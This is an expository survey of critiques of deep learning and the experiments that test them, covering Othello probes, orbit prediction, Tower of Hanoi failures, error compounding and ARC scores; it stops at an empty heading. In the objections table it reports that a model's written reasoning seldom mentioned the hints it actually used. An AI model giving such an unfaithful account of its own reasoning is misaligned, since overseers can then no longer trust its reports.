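This argument is close to Dreyfus's charge that symbolic AI committed a first step fallacy. The argument's second step was a fair description of ImageNet in 2018. The dispute is mainly about its first step, which each well-known version of the argument supports with an unstated premise.

Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) argued that the mathematics of deep learning was fine, and that problems arose when people misjudged which tasks it suits. In his view, it excelled at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories when data was plentiful and the test cases were close to the training cases. He considered understanding language a different kind of problem, because the possible sentences and meanings are unlimited.

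Marcus illustrated this with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. They could copy new even numbers, but when given 15, they answered 14. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the networks had learned that the last digit of the answer is always 0.

Language models break the open-ended task of writing into a series of classifications. Choosing the next token is a classification with a fixed list of options, and repeating it can produce any sentence. Marcus tacitly assumes that open-ended tasks cannot be broken down this way, although he came close to recognizing that they can when he wrote that "with enough imagination, the power of classification is immense".

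Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, said in a 2018 interview that deep learning's impressive achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". He meant that a system that learns only correlations cannot predict the effects of an intervention.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and that umbrellas and rain are either both present or both absent on 90% of days. In one model, rain makes people carry umbrellas, and in another, umbrellas cause rain. Both fit the data perfectly, and no amount of further observation of the same kind could show which is right. But if a law made everyone carry an umbrella every day, the first model would still predict rain on 50% of days, while the second would predict it on 90%.

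The mathematics is sound, but it applies to deep learning in general only if networks learn solely from passive observation. That isn't true of reinforcement learning, where the system learns from the results of its own actions, or of training on text, which is full of reports by people who have done experiments or already understand the causes. Pearl himself acknowledged the point about text in 2023.

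Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* criticizes the field for "conflating the notions of intelligence and automation". It describes a trained network as a static database that can only retrieve and blend what it stored during training, so it will fail on anything truly new. This assumes that fixed weights allow only retrieval, but a pocket calculator is also fixed and can add numbers that nobody has added before. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network has learned a procedure or a set of examples. The textbook also says that the largest language models have made no progress on novelty, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

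The charge is still current. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, calls deep networks "poor candidates" for producing AGI because of their many limitations.

### Replies from LeCun and others

LeCun agreed with part of the criticism. Marcus reports that LeCun and Hinton both wanted to move beyond training on labelled examples. LeCun proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a video, so that the video itself would provide the correct answers. Marcus replied that such systems would still need enormous amounts of data and still lack explicit variables, and that he saw no advance towards open-ended inference.

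Researchers tested this idea by training language models on text instead of video. The results showed that Marcus was right about the data but wrong about inference. LeCun does not see the models as a full vindication, because he now says that training on text cannot produce general intelligence.

In a 2022 essay on Marcus's call for symbols, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that both sides accept that symbolic reasoning is important but disagree about whether designers have to build it in or a network can learn it. This framing makes the dispute easier to test but leaves open how reliable learned symbolic reasoning would be.

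The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected at the time that Marcus had barely discussed deep learning's achievements, such as machine translation. He also argued that networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network converts a sentence into a representation and generates a new sentence from it, so it does more than sort inputs into categories.

### The ten objections today

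Marcus's paper lists ten objections to the deep learning of its day. In the table, "met" means current systems can largely do what he said deep learning could not, and "standing" means the fault remains.

| Objection | Evidence in 2018 | For it, 2025–26 | Against it, 2025–26 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It needs too much data | Networks needed thousands to billions of examples. People can learn "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21, from one definition | Hassabis still lists learning from a few examples among the missing abilities | GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person | Partly met |
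| 2. It is shallow and transfers poorly | Moving the paddle in the game Breakout defeated a trained network. Distracting sentences cut the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75% to 36% | Leading models fell short of the employee standard at Epoch AI | Fable 5 completed some of the varied projects in the Remote Labor Index | Partly met |
| 3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks failed to recombine commands in SCAN | A network trained to combine words could not learn "repeat nine times" | Language models write long programs and formal proofs, which consist of parts nested inside parts | Met |
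| 4. It struggles with open-ended inference | Reading systems did well mainly when the passage contained the answer | Astra's research plans at Epoch AI were not good enough to use | Language models routinely combine a text with background knowledge, and AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026 | Met |
| 5. It is not transparent | Networks had millions of weights without readable labels | In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time | Anthropic traced some steps inside another model, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line | Standing |
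| 6. It makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learned how towers of blocks fall with no physics built in | Vision-language models misreport some unusual colours | Training on text supplies broad knowledge, enough to answer Marcus's question of whether a pin makes a hole in a carrot | Met |
| 7. It cannot tell causes from correlations | Few deep learning researchers worked on causes | Astra misread the cause of the failures in its own experiment at Epoch AI | ARC-AGI-3 has no instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does | Partly met |
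| 8. It presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | GPT-5 scored zero in storing new long-term memories | A harness can supply current web pages and earlier notes | Partly met |
| 9. Its answers cannot be fully trusted | Networks took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle and defaced stop signs for speed limits | Resistant classifiers average only 46.7% under attack, as Bunzel found | CLIP copes with scrambled pictures about as well as people do, as Burgert and colleagues found | Standing |
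| 10. It is hard to engineer with | Google engineers called machine learning a "high-interest credit card" of technical debt | Two harness settings tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 | Developers can often give a model a new task by changing its instructions | Standing |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, the third objection still stands if read as requiring guaranteed systematicity, and so does the sixth if read as requiring designers to build in Newton's laws, as Marcus would have liked, rather than letting the network learn them from text.

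Marcus thought that many of his objections arose because networks cannot generalise beyond the space of their training examples. If so, those objections should all still hold or all have failed, and that has not happened. Networks have gained much of the ability he thought they lacked, while the three objections that still hold concern whether anyone can understand a network or guarantee what it will do. Broader training data may explain part of this, since fewer cases now fall outside it, but the ARC-AGI-3 games and the new proofs are hard to explain by broader data alone.

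Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, which he called "one tool among many" and compared to a power screwdriver, but to supplement it with symbolic systems, ideas from child psychology and harder tests. Developers have since partly adopted the hybrid approach he proposed. For example, a language model can add two long numbers by writing a line of code that an ordinary interpreter runs, which combines a network with a symbolic program. The network still has to learn when to use the interpreter and what code to write, so the combination is only as dependable as that learning.

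## Othello, planetary orbits and the Tower of Hanoi

A network trained on text or other sequences may rely on shortcuts, just as an image classifier may rely on texture. It could predict what comes next without learning the rules that produced the sequence. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts using a board game, simulated planets and old puzzles. They know the exact rules of each, so they can check what a network has learned.

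### Stochastic parrots

In their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical view of language models its best-known name, the "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They argued that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together in its training text, without reference to meaning.

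This combines two claims. The first, about meaning, is that a system trained only on text has no connection to the things the words refer to. Experiments can hardly settle this, because people disagree about what such a connection requires. The second, about mechanism, is that the model only recombines patterns of words and has no internal representation of what they describe. This can be tested, at least in small cases. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did so in *Emergent World Representations*, using a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

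### Finding the board inside a network

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may flip many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black and which are white.

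Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). They didn't give it the rules or tell it that the squares formed a grid. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

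To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences that were not in its training data.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, which are small, separate classifiers. A probe takes the network's activations, in this case the 512 numbers that a layer produces after the latest move, and predicts whether a particular square is black, white or empty. Researchers train the probe on some games and test it on others. If it does well, the activations must contain information about the board.

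A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong when it read the seventh of the network's eight layers. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a network with random weights, so training must have produced most of the information that the probe used. This comparison is needed because a powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves.

Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong on the trained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so working out its colour is a version of the exclusive-or problem, which no single weighted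 sum can solve. Probes trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" could read the board from weighted sums.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and watched what happened to the predicted moves. They kept all the weights fixed and used gradient descent on the activations x themselves:

x′ = x − α × (slope of the probe's error with respect to x),

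where α is the step size and the error measures how far the probe's reading is from a board that the experimenters have chosen. This is much like making an adversarial example, except that it alters the inside of the network instead of the input. It could, for example, turn a white disc at square E6 black in the activations while the list of moves stayed the same. Later layers tended to restore the original disc, so Li and colleagues repeated the change in each of the last five layers.

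The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. For each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. It averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the change. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

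Recombination has an especially hard time explaining the impossible boards, because no training game could have contained them. The parrot claim's account of mechanism is false for this network. The result also seems to hold for other designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. But Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, and 20 million games is a lot of training data for it.

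### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a much less encouraging result from planets. Their experiment follows the history of astronomy. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which let him predict where each planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a law of force,

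F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions about which Kepler's ellipses are silent, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict like Kepler had also learned what Newton knew.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets would not move.

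Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further on a small amount of new data, to output forces instead of positions. They first supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of its predictions gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

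The task was possible with the right information. A very simple method used the true masses, velocities and positions, and based each answer on the two most similar known cases. From its answers, symbolic regression produced Newton's law in all five samples.

That comparison may seem unfair because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have inferred it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses in a system never change, the network then only had to learn how the force varied with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, and its force law was also wrong.

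The network could predict so well without the law because orbits are regular. Suppose a planet goes round a circle in equal steps. Each new coordinate is then a fixed multiple of the current one, minus the one before:

x(next) = c·x(now) − x(before).

For steps of 60 degrees, c is 1. Starting from 1 and 0.5, the rule gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, then −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and so on round the circle. A network could estimate c from three earlier positions and predict the planet's position indefinitely without representing mass or force. Ellipses need a more complicated rule, and nobody has worked out which rule this network used, but any such rule would be a shortcut that works perfectly on the training task and doesn't help answer questions about forces.

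Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared in the training text of all three, but they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise an inverse-square law from ten examples.

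### What each prediction task requires

The Othello and orbit results are compatible because the two prediction tasks require a network to learn different things. Legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of discs all over the board, so a network can hardly predict them reliably without working out the state of most of the board. However, a network can learn to predict a planet's next position from its recent positions without learning any law of force.

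The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues looked for a representation that the network used for its original task, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network carried over to a new task. Vafa and colleagues also applied this kind of test to Othello. They took a transformer trained on the game and fine-tuned it on sets of 100 examples, with each board arbitrarily labelled 0 or 1. They checked whether the network treated different boards differently, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The network was more likely to confuse boards that required the same predictions, a mistake its original training had never penalised.

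Still, what the model had learned about the board was useful beyond the original task. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without any training on Othello games.

Training on a sequence therefore seems to produce roughly as much of a world model as the predictions require, so the choice of data is very important. The orbit network learned from coordinates alone, whereas a language model's training text includes worked physics problems, and predicting the next number in one of those often requires working out the force. The orbit study is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding of the underlying law, but much weaker evidence that networks cannot learn such laws from richer data.

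### The Tower of Hanoi

A system can learn a rule and still fail to carry it out. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models failed completely on long versions of simple puzzles. The paper started one of the year's most public arguments about AI.

Their main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first one. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. This takes T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

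Shojaee and colleagues also used a puzzle about swapping checkers, one about stacking blocks, and a river crossing in which actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. These puzzles have an advantage over ordinary mathematics tests because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. The team tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the last two with versions that did not reason before answering. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens.

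The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although most were well below their token limit.

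Two other findings suggested that the models were not applying a general method. When the prompt included the complete solution procedure, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also solved the 31-move, five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples of the river crossing might be rarer on the web. If so, the models relied partly on similar solutions in their training data.

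### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, appeared within days and argued that the test itself caused the collapse. One of its objections is certainly correct. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from their revised paper, but pointed out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

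The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve discs need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, while thirteen need about 82,000. The limit therefore explains failures at 13 discs and above, but the collapse began at seven or eight. Lawsen suggested that models were cutting their answers short, and cited one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but in many runs the model made an illegal move long before the end. With ten discs, the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves.

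Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. Several did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one proves little about reasoning. They compared it to a student using software in an exam on integration.

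Both replies have some merit. A model that writes the right program has the rule in a usable form, wherever it came from, and for most practical purposes that is enough. But writing the program doesn't show that the model could have found the rule for an unfamiliar puzzle, and the failures that occurred even when the prompt included the procedure remain unexplained.

### How small errors add up

Simple arithmetic explains part of the collapse. If each move is correct with probability p and mistakes are independent, the probability of n correct moves in a row is pⁿ. The table shows this probability for three values of p.

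| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

*The Illusion of Thinking* counts a run with one mistake as a complete failure. Under that rule, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right completes the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi about 36% of the time, and one that gets 99.99% right completes it about 90% of the time. A tiny difference in accuracy per move can therefore be mistaken for a difference in whether a model can reason at all.

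But as the puzzles grew, Claude's success rate dropped later and more steeply than it would have if its mistakes were independent. A first mistake around move 100 suggests an accuracy of about 99% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved only 73% of five-disc puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At each step the attention mechanism should pick out a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors are correlated, so they build up as the task gets longer. They do no harm until their total crosses a threshold, and then the model outputs a wrong token. In the case where there are two directions in which an error can go, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c reduces to

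a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. Suppose that half of all 200-move runs are perfect. With independent mistakes, 71% of 100-move runs and 25% of 400-move runs would be perfect. With this formula the figures are 94% and 16%, so accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

They tested the general formula on eight tasks, sending about 200,000 prompts to three models from 2025. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the discs at random so that memorised solutions would be useless, and gave the models a rule that requires no planning. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long runs, and the formula fitted the accuracy curve well. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model follow one fixed method.

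Raju and Netrapalli conclude that noise, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact that the models failed even when they were given the procedure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. Neither side disputes that these models could not carry out a known procedure for hundreds of steps in one pass. An ordinary program does not have this problem, because it executes its rule exactly every time.

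### LeCun's argument from compounding error

LeCun has long used a more general version of this arithmetic against language models. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token from the ones before it. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Halving e only doubles the length the model can manage. In September 2025, he was still telling audiences that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

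The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The puzzle results show that correlation can make errors on long tasks more or less common than the formula predicts. The second assumption matters much more. A reasoning model can go back and correct a wrong step, so a mistake along the way doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong.

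Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, considers a hard checker, a program that labels each step valid or invalid, such as Lean for mathematical proofs. If a step fails, the model tries again. Suppose it gets each step right 90% of the time and a task has 1,000 steps. Without a checker, the chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. With a perfect checker, the model finishes after about 1,000/0.9, or 1,111, attempts at single steps. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the chance of success no longer falls exponentially.

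The checker needn't be perfect. If a model gets 99% of steps right and the checker misses one mistake in a hundred, about one accepted step in 10,000 is wrong. The chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right rises from 0.004% to about 90%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that correction can work even without a checker. They took the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which needs 1,048,575 moves, and used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call to the model received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a margin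 of k is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting gives the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The chance of getting a million moves right is then about 99.9%, compared with effectively zero without voting, and the system did make every move correctly.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. But on the full puzzle, some steps were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong and tended to contain the same errors.

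People had supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so this tested execution rather than problem-solving. The result still refutes the idea that autoregressive models can't be reliable over long tasks. LeCun's argument now applies only to work in which neither a program nor a vote can reliably catch mistakes. For example, GPT-6 Astra misread the failed runs at Epoch AI, and it might have made the same mistake on further attempts.

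### Such puzzles in 2026

Models still had difficulty writing out long solutions by hand in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that performance collapses sharply beyond a certain length. *LEAD* (2026) examines how models recover from mistakes. It gives them the best strategy and asks them to list every move and the resulting position without tools, so that researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of where the discs were. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study "context anxiety", its name for a change in models' behaviour on long tasks. This change may be related to the early stopping that Lawsen described.

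Stronger models have replaced GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro since then. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, which required long series of actions in games whose rules it had to discover. That is harder than following a known procedure, although the game shows the new position after every action, which makes mistakes easier to notice. A model with a code interpreter doesn't need to list the Tower of Hanoi moves itself. It can write a program of a few lines that works out all the moves for 20 discs in seconds on an ordinary computer.

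## The ARC puzzles and the attempt to measure intelligence apart from skill

Many textbooks explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that solves it may have learned the answer from one of them. To avoid this problem, François Chollet gave each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) its own rule. In 2024 ordinary language models failed nearly all of the puzzles. By December 2026 AI systems had scored above 90% on all three versions of the test, and people were arguing about what those scores measured.

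### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a more general ability to learn it. But a chess program may play well because its designers understood chess, or because it has practised on more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

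In Chollet's view, researchers need intelligence to build a chess program, but the finished program needn't have any. He thought AI researchers confuse their own intelligence with the program's when they complain that observers stop calling something intelligent as soon as a machine can do it.

Chollet ranked systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. Local generalisation means coping with new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means coping with surprises across a wide range of related tasks, as a robot would have to do to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which he equated with general intelligence, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought machine learning had reached only the local kind.

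A test of the extreme kind has to be new to the developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric questions like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had worked out how to solve such questions and written the method into the program.

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution a learner cannot get from the training examples alone. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full version defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs and averages the result over many tasks.

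Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game with a generalisation difficulty of 60. System A starts with 10 units of relevant information and needs 20 more, so it scores 60/30 = 2. System B also starts with 10 but needs 590 more, so it scores 60/600 = 0.1. By this measure, A is twenty times as intelligent as B. Suppose B's developers then give it 580 of those units before the test by training it on similar games. Its score is still 0.1, because the information has only moved from experience to priors. But a tester who sees only the test will find that B needed 10 units and A needed 20, and will rank B higher.

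Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, and nobody knows how much of a language model's training text is relevant to a particular puzzle. ARC is therefore designed to limit both priors and experience. Its puzzles use only basic concepts that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and movement, and each has just a few examples.

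*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) treats general intelligence, on this definition, as a matter of degree, since a system that learns more efficiently can acquire a broader range of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The doubt is fair, since a doctor with forty years of experience may learn slowly and still reason well about patients. But efficient learning is the part of intelligence at issue in the debate over deep learning, because critics say that networks can only reuse what they have seen.

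### One puzzle, step by step

Here is a small puzzle in the style of ARC, with 0 for black, 1 for grey and 2 for red. Real ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30.

| Example 1 | Answer 1 | Example 2 | Answer 2 | Example 3 | Answer 3 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
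| 0 1 0 1 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 2 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 2 | 0 1 0 0 |

In all three examples, the grey cells in each column drop to the bottom and the tallest stack turns red. The test grid has three grey cells in the second column and one each in the third and fourth. The answer, from the top row down, is 0 0 0 0, 0 2 0 0, 0 2 0 0 and 0 2 1 1, and a solver has to get every cell right.

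The first two examples also fit another rule, in which the column with the highest starting cell turns red. The third example rules this out, because the highest cell is in the first column and the red stack is in the fourth. A solver that had seen only the first two examples could pick the wrong rule, reproduce both answers and then fail the test.

Programs that solve ARC puzzles can fail in the same way. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes his method and warns that a program can match every example and still give the wrong answer on the test grid.

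### From 5% to 91% on the grid puzzles

GPT-3 scored 0% on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Smaller systems built for the puzzles did much better. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during its 2024 contest. *ARC-AGI-2* takes this rise as evidence for test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle. The system can search through possible solutions or train its weights a little further on the puzzle's examples.

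In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Three months later ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. But ARC Prize (2025) said at the launch that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

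*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% in the 2025 contest, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winners, a team from NVIDIA, had fine-tuned a network with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Systems not bound by the contest's hardware limits were already scoring much higher. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at just under $8 per puzzle.

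ARC Prize announced the results of its next contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

Better general-purpose models explain part of the rise from 24%. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites a test in which the openly available Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% at $0.45 per puzzle before contestants trained it further, although that test had no time limit. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that contestants could build around such a model. Several copies of a larger Qwen model each write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and another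 stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model's 176 billion parameters on four modest graphics processors, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored many of its numbers with three bits each. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component, so the result doesn't point to one new idea that the field had been missing.

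### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each step the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. Early levels introduce the elements of a game one at a time, and later levels combine them.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit for that level, and that later levels count for more. For example, a game might have three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions. A player who needs 10, 40 and 30 actions earns credits of 1, 0.25 and 1, for a total of (1 + 0.5 + 3)/6 = 75%. If the same player never finished the third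 level, the total would be 25%. The formula is so strict that OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%, although people can solve every game.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that all the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%. In September ARC Prize gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9%, which drew most of the attention.

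### Why the harness changed the scores so much

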